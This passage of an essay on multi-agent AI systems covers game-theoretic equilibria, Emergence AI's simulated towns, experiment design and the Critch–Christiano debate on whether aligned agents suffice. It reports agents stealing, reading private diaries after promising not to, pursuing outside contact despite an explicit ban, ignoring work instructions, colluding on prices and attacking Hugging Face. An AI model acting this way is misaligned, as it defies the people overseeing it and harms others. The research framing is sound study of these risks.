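Even the complete rule can't predict how a particular group will end up. El and colleagues ran each combination of agents, question and graph four times, and the runs often ended differently, so one group might keep its initial majority while an identical one overturned it. The rule was much better at predicting how common each outcome would be. On average, its predicted shares were off by about 3 percentage points for mathematics problems and 5 for political statements. An operator with thousands of similar groups could use such a forecast, but it would be less useful to someone who depends on a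 single group.

The study also leaves out much of what real agents do. The graphs never changed during a run, and the rule uses only which side a message supports, not its reasoning. El and colleagues suggest testing whether the fitted weights still predict the outcome when someone changes links, messages or initial opinions partway through. That would better test whether the weights describe causes.

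### Why one game can have many outcomes

The reruns differed because language models choose their words partly at random. In theory, games with payoffs can also end differently because many of them have several equilibria. The collective risk dilemma described at the start has one equilibrium with a welfare of 10 and another with a welfare of 4, under the same rules and objectives.

Repeating a game usually adds many equilibria. The folk theorem covers games that repeat without a known end. Roughly, if players care enough about the future, almost any pattern of play in such a game can be an equilibrium, as long as each player's average payoff is higher than the lowest payoff the others could force on it.

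In the public goods game with four players and k = 2, for example, a player can always secure a payoff of 1 by keeping its unit. Suppose the players settle into one of the patterns below, and everybody stops contributing for good if anyone fails to contribute when the pattern requires it. The last column shows the minimum weight each round must have, relative to the previous round, for nobody to gain by breaking the pattern.

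| Pattern | Average welfare per round | Each round must count for at least |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody ever contributes | 4 | 0% |
| Everybody contributes in every second round | 6 | 58% |
| Three players always contribute, one never does | 7 | 50% |
| Everybody always contributes | 8 | 33% |

In the last row, a player that contributes gets 2 in every round. If it keeps its unit once, it gets 2.5 in that round but only 1 in each later round. It gains 0.5 now and loses 1 in every round after that. If each round counts for a fraction d of the one before, the later losses add up to d/(1 − d), which is at least the 0.5 gained when d is at least one third.

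If each round counts for 90% as much as the last, all four patterns are equilibria. One group could therefore produce twice as much welfare as another with the same payoffs, self-interested objective and patience. Which pattern the players follow depends on what they expect of one another, and that may come from their past, their habits or chance. So in this game, even structure and goals together aren't enough to predict the outcome.

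They still rule out some patterns. For example, two players will not contribute for ever while the other two never do, because each contributor would get only 1 per round. A contributor that stopped would get 1.5 in that round and at least 1 in each later round. If the players know which round is the last and all reason backwards from it, the only equilibrium is for nobody ever to contribute.

Some features of the outcome can be predicted even when there are many equilibria. In the El Farol problem, suppose each of the 100 people either always goes or always stays home. Any group of 60 can be the ones who go, so there are about 10^28 equilibria, all with an attendance of exactly 60. Someone who knows the bar's capacity and the visitors' preferences can therefore predict how many people will go, but not which ones.

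### Emergence AI's simulated towns

The New York company Emergence AI has twice built a simulated town and run several copies of it, each on a different model. *EMERGENCE WORLD* describes the first experiment, released in May 2026, which had five towns of ten agents each. Every town had the same roles, such as engineer or conflict mediator, the same starting conditions and the same rules, which prohibited theft, violence, arson and deception.

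Crime and survival differed widely between the towns. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that the agents running on Claude committed no crimes, while those running on Grok committed about 180 and died out within four days. *239个AI Agent在加州社区实验四周并形成自组织社交与章程* (Huxiu, 2026) reports 683 crimes in the Gemini town, where every agent survived. All the agents in the GPT town died. A fifth town, which mixed the models, had 352 crimes and only three surviving agents at the end.

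The second experiment began on 29 June 2026 with newer models and eight towns. Seven towns each ran on a single model: Claude Opus 4.8, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Mistral Medium 3.5 or Qwen 3.7 Max. The eighth ran on a mix of them. Qubit's *Több AI-ágenst összezártak egy szimulált városban* (2026) describes the setup the towns shared. Each had the same ten agent profiles, a bank, a library, a police station and more than 120 tools. Agents bought energy with credits, which they could earn or steal, and the system permanently deleted any agent that spent 24 hours without energy. The company also staged three incidents: a phishing campaign, a false memo about a plan to shut down the towns, and a leak of the agents' private diaries.

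The Grok town again ended on the fourth day. Most of the others ran for 16 days, and the mixed town for 21, according to Inc. Russia. When a search tool for the leaked diaries appeared, nine Gemini agents ran 185 searches. The GPT agents ran eleven, all to find out what had leaked about the tool, and none of them read another agent's notes. One Qwen agent looked through the others' notes six times after saying it would not read them because integrity mattered more.

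Actualno's *Нова притеснителна симулация* reports that every agent had a name, personality traits, a role and an overall goal for its life in the town. The profiles, and therefore the instructed goals, were the same in every town. Any real differences between the towns must therefore come from differences in the models' dispositions or in the goals they acquired in training. A forecast based on the town's layout and rules, even with the instructed goals added, would have been the same for all seven single-model towns.

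However, it is hard to know which of these differences are due to chance. Emergence AI ran each version of the second town only once, and its researchers warn that this can't show how often any of these events would happen. If every town had a 50% chance of dying out, whatever its model, any two towns would still have different fates half of the time. The ten agents in a town also don't count as ten separate tests of a model, because they affect one another. One agent can also skew a town's totals, as in the Gemini town, where a single agent ran 140 of the 185 searches.

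The two Grok towns are the closest thing to a repeated run. Both died out by the fourth day, but the two runs used different versions of the model and the town.

Some results were the same in every town. Each of the eight developed its own jargon, which started with one agent and spread to the others within days. In the towns that received the false memo, no agents checked it before they reacted. The DeepSeek agents published a correction after 2 hours and 45 minutes, but agents in the town still referred to the shutdown as a real threat more than 500 times over the next five days. These results could come from the structure, since all the agents read the same noticeboard, but they could equally come from habits that today's language models share. Researchers would have to change the town too to tell which.

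Verdict reports that in the first experiment, Claude agents followed the rules in a town of their own but stole and intimidated others in a town shared with other models. In the second experiment, some agents that did dozens or even hundreds of harmful things a day among copies of themselves almost stopped when they lived with other models. A model's behaviour among copies of itself is therefore a poor guide to how it will act among other models.

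Emergence AI, which sells agent systems to businesses, concludes from the phishing campaign that customers should build protection into the system around the agents instead of relying on the agents' judgement. Qubit points out that the company's own products work this way. The advice may still be right, because agents in all seven towns that faced the campaign recognised the threat and some of them engaged with it anyway.

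### What it would take to divide the credit

To separate the effects of structure and goals, researchers need to vary both in the same experiment. A factorial design tests every combination, as in the four cells of the table with the cap. Testing one change at a time can be badly misleading. Adding the cap to the first group raises the harvest by 144 units, and changing its goal raises it by 152. Adding these effects to the group's original harvest of 16 units gives 312, but making both changes produces only 160.

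Some of the studies described earlier come close to this design. Chupilkin tested every combination of five trading rules and four models, though all the traders had the same objective. Willis and colleagues combined different attitudes, models and group sizes, which makes it possible to test whether a larger group does more harm under one attitude than another. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) addresses the related problem of separating a model's effect from the effect of the character it plays.

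Feng and colleagues list six influences on the behaviour of a simulated society: the model, the personas, the topology, memory, the prompts and the rules of the environment. Testing every combination of just two versions of each would take 1,280 runs, at 20 runs for each of the 64 combinations. An interaction between two influences is a difference between two differences, so measuring it as precisely as a single difference takes twice as many runs per combination.

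Researchers also have to check that a new prompt has changed the agents' goal. Classifying agents by their prompts would have put the Claude agents in Emergence AI's second experiment in the wrong row of the table. These agents decided by themselves to contact people outside the simulation and received replies from four. According to Inc. Russia, they kept pursuing this aim through four rounds of restrictions, including an explicit ban in their system prompt. When the researchers cut off contact, the agents took a "vow of silence" and sent about 81% fewer messages, although their instructions were to keep working.

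Agents may also respond to the experiment itself. Huxiu describes a review of 576 simulations in which models could guess the aim of the study in about 65% of cases. Some group effects disappeared or reversed when the reviewers ran the simulations again. If adding a cap makes the purpose of a study obvious, agents may hold back because they think the researchers want them to, and the researchers would then wrongly attribute that restraint to the cap itself. Presenting the same game through several stories would help reveal this.

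A change in structure can also give agents more computation. In *Towards a Science of Collective AI*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose measuring the collaboration gain, Γ, by dividing a team's performance by the best performance of a single agent with the same total budget. Suppose a chain of agents solves 60% of a set of tasks and a star solves 66%, but a single agent with the star's budget solves 70%. The star's Γ is 66/70, or 0.94, so Fan and colleagues would not count its improvement over the chain as a gain from collaboration.

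Equal budgets are a sensible requirement, but comparing a team with a single-agent baseline only shows whether to form a team at all. Choosing between a chain and a star requires comparing those two structures on equal budgets.

A good factorial experiment can measure an interaction, but it can't always divide the credit for an outcome between the factors. Suppose the group in the first row of the table gets both a cap and the second goal, and its harvest rises from 16 to 160. If the cap is added first, it accounts for all 144 units and the new goal adds nothing. If the goal is added first, it raises the harvest by 152 and the cap then lowers it by 8. Lloyd Shapley proposed averaging over all possible orders, which would credit the cap with 68 units and the goal with 76. But an operator deciding whether to add a cap can't use the average, because the cap raises the harvest by 144 units for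 agents with the original goal and lowers it by 8 for agents with the second.

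## Whether good individual goals are enough

Since goals affect what a group does, giving every agent a good goal might seem enough to keep the group from doing harm. Many people who study multi-agent risks deny this. They claim that agents can each be aligned, in the sense of doing what the people they serve want, and still do harm together. Whether this is true depends on what "aligned" means:

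- **User-aligned** agents each serve their own user faithfully.
- **Group-aligned** agents each want what is best for everyone in the group.
- **Coordinated** agents are group-aligned and also have a way to fit their actions together, such as a message channel, a fixed order or an enforceable contract.

The public goods game proves that good individual goals are not enough when agents are user-aligned, because the group does badly when each player faithfully serves its own user. Group-aligned agents are a harder test of this claim, because they have no conflict of interest.

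### Three agents and three slots

Suppose three agents each have to back up a different database tonight, and there are three time slots. If two agents pick the same slot, their backups interfere and the whole job fails. All three agents want every backup to succeed. They can't communicate, and nothing distinguishes one agent from another.

There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 combinations of choices, and in six of them the agents pick three different slots. Agents that choose at random therefore succeed 22% of the time.

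Kinder or cleverer agents would do no better. Identical agents with the same information choose the slots with the same probabilities, p₁, p₂ and p₃, so their chance of success is 6p₁p₂p₃. Because the probabilities add up to 1, their product is largest when each is one third, which again gives a 6/27 chance of success.

| Arrangement | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| A shared habit leads all three to the first slot | 0% |
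| All three choose at random | 22% |
| One agent takes the first slot, and the others know this | 50% |
| One agent assigns the slots in a message | 100% |
| The operator numbers the agents, and each takes the slot with its number | 100% |

None of these arrangements changes the agents' goals. The message works reliably only if the agents know whose assignment to follow, since all three might send different assignments at once.

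Agents that can see the result and try again also do better. If each agent that is alone in its slot stays there, and the others choose again among the slots that nobody has kept, the group succeeds within two rounds 58% of the time and within five rounds 95% of the time.

Group-aligned agents can also misjudge what would help the group, as Gemini's all-Collective groups of 64 did in the common-pool game. If "group-aligned" also meant knowing the right strategy, the claim that good goals are enough would no longer be about goals alone. Good goals also don't rule out a collective bias like the one in the naming game, where the reward didn't favour any word.

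### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues divide the failures of multi-agent systems into three types. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to work together, as with the backups. In conflict, agents with different objectives do worse than they could have done by cooperating, as in the public goods game. In collusion, agents cooperate where people wanted them to compete.

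Agents that coordinate well can still harm people whose interests their shared objective leaves out. When the two sellers in the Cournot game colluded by cutting their output together, both gained at their customers' expense. A message channel that would solve the backup agents' problem would also help those sellers keep prices high.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that can lead to such failures. Some agents may know things that others don't, agents may be unable to make believable promises, and competition or training may favour harmful traits. The links between agents can spread a local fault, and their reactions to one another can make the whole system unstable. A group can also develop goals or abilities that its members lack, and having many agents gives attackers more openings. Better goals would help with some of these more than others. A commitment problem arises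 when two agents would both gain from exchanging promises but neither has reason to trust the other's promise. Group-aligned agents would have less need for such promises, but they could still lack information that others hold.

### Two agents revising the same result

Agents with different objectives may also end up with a compromise. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and Earle (2025), in *Convergence Dynamics of Agent-to-Agent Interactions with Misaligned Objectives*, calculated where this compromise lies in a simple model. Two agents, W and U, take turns revising a shared list of numbers, and each moves it a small step towards its own target:

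w = u − ηS_W(u − w\*), then u = w − ηS_U(w − u\*).

Here w and u are the list after each agent's turn, w\* and u\* are the two targets, and η is the step size. The matrices S_W and S_U describe how strongly each agent corrects errors in different directions, which depends on the examples in its prompt. With very small steps, the list settles where the two agents' corrections cancel out.

For a single number, this is a weighted average. Suppose the agents revise a project's budget, and W wants 100 while U wants 200.

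| Strength of W's pull : U's pull | Budget settles at | W misses its target by | U misses its target by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 : 1 | 150 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 : 3 | 175 | 75 | 25 |
| 1 : 9 | 190 | 90 | 10 |

With larger steps, the budget never settles. If each agent moves it halfway to its own target, the budget ends up alternating between about 133 and 167, and the last agent to edit it before the deadline gets a result closer to its target.

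Cosentino and colleagues point out that a designer who knows the prompts and objectives can calculate these errors before the agents start. The designer needs to know the rules of the exchange as well as the gap between the goals. If the targets are the same, both agents reach them, because taking turns on a result that both can see lets them coordinate, unlike the backup agents.

The compromise suits neither agent, but it can still be the best outcome for the group. Suppose each agent's loss is the strength of its pull multiplied by the squared distance from its target. The pulls then cancel out at the point where the sum of the two losses is smallest, which is the point an arbiter who cared equally about both losses would choose. The compromise does harm when the middle is useless to everyone, as when one agent wants a meeting in Paris, the other wants it in New York, and the midpoint is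 in the Atlantic.

One agent can also exploit the other. Cosentino and colleagues show how to design a prompt that cancels the other agent's corrections, so the attacker reaches its target exactly and the victim is left with a lasting error. Experiments with small trained models and GPT-5-mini agreed with the theory. However, the task was linear regression (fitting a simple formula to data), and the agents did not negotiate over their targets.

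### Harm that no single change would prevent

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) describe how Google DeepMind aims to prevent severe harm from artificial general intelligence. They distinguish four areas of risk: misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. They call an AI system misaligned if it knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend. A structural risk is a harm from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems that nobody could have prevented simply by changing one person's behaviour or one system's alignment or safety controls.

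This definition does not cover what would happen if all the agents changed at once. Suppose the three backup agents choose slots at random, and a developer fixes their choices one at a time without telling the other agents. Fixing any one agent's choice leaves the chance of success at 22%. Fixing a second agent on a different slot raises it to 33%, and fixing the third on the remaining slot raises it to 100%.

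In the Braess example with 40 drivers, one public-spirited driver who goes back to a wide road shortens the average journey by less than a minute. If all 40 cared about total travel time, they could shorten the average journey by about 15 minutes. A structural risk in DeepMind's sense can therefore depend on the agents' goals.

The definition also classifies some overloads differently even though they have the same cause. Suppose a service accepts 600 requests a minute and ten assistants each send 65, for a total of 650. This overload is not structural, because if any one assistant stopped, the other nine would send only 585. If each assistant sends 100, the overload is structural, because the other nine would still send 900.

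The operator also counts as "one person", and could prevent both overloads by raising the limit or enforcing a quota. DeepMind's definition therefore fits best where nobody controls the shared setting, as in a market or an arms race. It fits the Hugging Face incident less well, because one company ran the agents and could arguably have prevented the joint attack by changing its own controls.

Shah and colleagues leave structural risks out of their technical plan because each one often needs its own approach, and many need new norms or institutions that a single developer can't easily create. But they expect alignment research to help with these risks too. If developers can train models toward any target they choose, regulators can require models to follow rules that are hard to state precisely.

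### Critch's argument

Critch introduced robust agent-agnostic processes in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, a post published on 31 March 2021. The post gives the example of a group walking to a restaurant. If something distracts one walker, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. Different people may lead at different times, but the group still gets there. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can even be easier than persuading one member to stay away.

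Critch applies the idea to a fictional economy that he calls the Production Web. Companies adopt software that automates management, and those that hold back fall behind. Highly automated companies begin trading with one another and in time no longer need anyone else. Regulators can't keep up. People enjoy cheap goods for a while, but eventually the companies use up resources that people need and machines don't, such as farmland and drinking water.

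He then changes who does what. In one version, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies instead of losing their business to digital currencies. The ending is the same each time, because competitive pressure rewards anyone who speeds up production.

Critch recommends giving agents strong preferences against pushing people aside and also reducing competitive pressure, and considers both arguably necessary. He also notes that some agent-agnostic processes are good, such as a market in which private regulators compete to find better ways of controlling AI.

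The different versions of the story swap the agents that carry out each step, but in all of them the companies aim, loosely, to maximise production. The stories therefore can't show that the ending would be the same if the companies had different goals, especially since Critch wrote the endings himself.

### Christiano's reply

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a similar objection in the comments. He asked why companies would maximise production if their AI systems were aligned with the shareholders. He argued that an aligned system that saw the company heading for disaster would explain the situation to the board and try to get people to cooperate to avoid it. It would also work to secure food and water if its owners were running short.

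Critch answered that the board would already have told its automated chief executive to check in less often, because check-ins slow the company down and its competitors have cut theirs too. Every board wishes the others would stop cutting check-ins, but they fail to reach an agreement. In his view, each system serves its board well enough under the circumstances, while all the boards gradually lose control.

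Christiano would call such a system misaligned, because it keeps its owners satisfied from one decision to the next while moving away from what they really want. Part of the dispute is therefore about words. Critch treats alignment as a matter of degree and warns against rounding "almost perfect" up to "perfect", noting that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is practically zero.

The two also disagree about how much it costs to look after people. Christiano imagined an economy in which the average saver reinvests 99% of income and a more generous saver reinvests 95%. He estimated that by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, the generous saver's share would have fallen by about half. If growth is proportional to saving, it would fall by only about 31%. He expects that an aligned company could afford to keep people safe and comfortable.

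Critch expects caution to be a bigger disadvantage in the early stages, when people who care mainly about power can gain a lead and others feel forced to copy them. The size of the disadvantage depends heavily on the gap in growth rates. If two companies start out equal and the careful one grows by 4% a year while its rival grows by 5%, the careful one will be 83% of its rival's size after 20 years. If they grow by 10% and 20% instead, it will be 18% of its rival's size.

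| | What Critch must assume | What Christiano must assume |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | Companies can agree on trades but not on slowing down together | Aligned agents warn people, who can then make and enforce an agreement |
| Competition | Caution costs enough for careful companies to lose their influence | Caution costs so little that careful companies keep much of it |
| Speed | Owners give up control before they see where the process leads | Agents or owners see the danger while they can still change course |

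### Can aligned agents bargain their way out?

Cosmos Institute's *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* takes an optimistic view of bargaining, arguing that AI agents could help people think and act well enough to escape zero-sum traps. The title refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that people affected by an externality could agree on an efficient solution if bargaining were free and their rights were clear. An agent that negotiates at almost no cost brings the world closer to free bargaining.

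But making negotiation easy doesn't remove the reasons to hide information. Suppose a seller has an item it doesn't need, and a buyer values the item at either 40 or 100, with equal probability. Only the buyer knows which. The seller's agent can name one final price. At 39, the buyer always accepts. At 99, the buyer accepts half the time, so the seller receives 49.50 on average. An agent loyal to the seller therefore asks for 99, and half the time the sale falls through, even though a lower price would have benefited both sides.

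Letting the buyer name the price would solve this case, but no bargaining rule works in general. In 1983, Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if both sides have private information and might or might not gain from trading, no voluntary rule secures every worthwhile trade without an outside subsidy. The theorem applies to user-aligned agents however capable they are. Group-aligned agents could avoid this problem by telling each other what the item is worth to them.

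Christiano's side relies on governments as well as bargaining between companies. In the same discussion, Carl Shulman argued that a handful of major governments have the power to force a slowdown, and that aligned advisers would warn their leaders of the danger. These governments already regulate companies for much less serious reasons, and they have avoided nuclear war. Shulman thought they might still knowingly take enormous risks, but he considered it unlikely.

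This reply is weakest when events move quickly. One commenter described a war in which aligned but overconfident military systems make threats that they will carry out automatically, and the conflict escalates before anyone can intervene. Shulman replied that this would require people to hand over control completely and irreversibly to systems that were bad at forecasting disaster. The commenter thought this could happen if leaders trusted systems that had done well in other areas.

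By the end, Christiano agreed that aligned agents don't automatically bargain well, and Critch agreed that better alignment would help. They still disagreed about where an additional researcher could do the most good. The experiments with language models can't settle this, because their agents were not reliably aligned and the stakes were low.

### Arguments for governing the shared setting

By 2026, the idea that safety depends on more than individual models had spread well beyond this exchange. In *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, a November essay for the magazine Noema, Bariach and Law (2026) argue that building well-behaved AI one model at a time isn't enough, because safety will depend on the world agents share.

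Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, compares the European Union's AI Act, which evaluates individual models, to the way regulators examined individual banks before the financial crisis. A bank can look sound on its own even though every other bank holds the same assets and would have to sell them at the same time. He also argues that liability law depends on identifying an actor, an action and a harm, which fails when the cause is spread over thousands of interactions.

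Better records could help courts assign liability. Srinivasan (2026) points to OpenTelemetry, a software project that has published common conventions for tracing agents' actions, tool calls and decisions. Protocols such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol and Google's A2A already define how agents communicate across providers' systems. Records can show who did what, but a court would still have to decide how to divide responsibility when no single action was enough to cause the harm.

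The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Memo* (2026) draws lessons from financial markets, autonomous vehicles and legal systems. Stock exchanges, for example, suspend trading when prices fall too quickly, whatever the traders' motives. The operator of a shared message board could likewise pause it when traffic suddenly rises. The operator would not need to judge any agent's goals, but the pause would also interrupt agents doing useful work.

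### Objections to governing the setting

Critics can question whether the danger comes from well-behaved agents. Fortunato's article describes each step towards the OpenAI agents' messaging system as individually rational, but rational steps can still serve bad goals. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke their task instructions, so the incident is not an example of aligned agents doing harm together. In 2021, Vanessa Kosoy made the same criticism of Critch's stories. If the fault lies in the agents, rules for the shared setting may limit the damage without fixing the agents.

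Blaming the system may also let developers off too easily. DeepMind's definition shows how this could happen, though the argument for shared rules doesn't imply it. Each of ten developers could truthfully say that changing its own assistant would not have prevented the overload. Charging every developer for its assistant's share of the traffic would remove this excuse, because the charge wouldn't depend on whether changing any one assistant would have prevented the overload.

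Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, warns that incentives, monitoring and enforcement may not work for agents that make decisions people cannot interpret, at unprecedented speed and scale. He calls for new technical and legal infrastructure to support inclusivity, visibility and liability. A rule built into a shared system can take effect as quickly as the agents act, unlike a regulator's later review of the records.

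Finally, someone has to control the setting in which agents interact. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* considers both strict limits on what agents can do and polycentric governance, in which several authorities share control. Strict limits are practical inside one company, but agents on the open internet answer to many owners and governments. In one of Critch's stories, governments demand detailed reports from automated companies. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract business, and the stricter ones have to follow or lose influence, like the boards that wanted to keep their check-ins.
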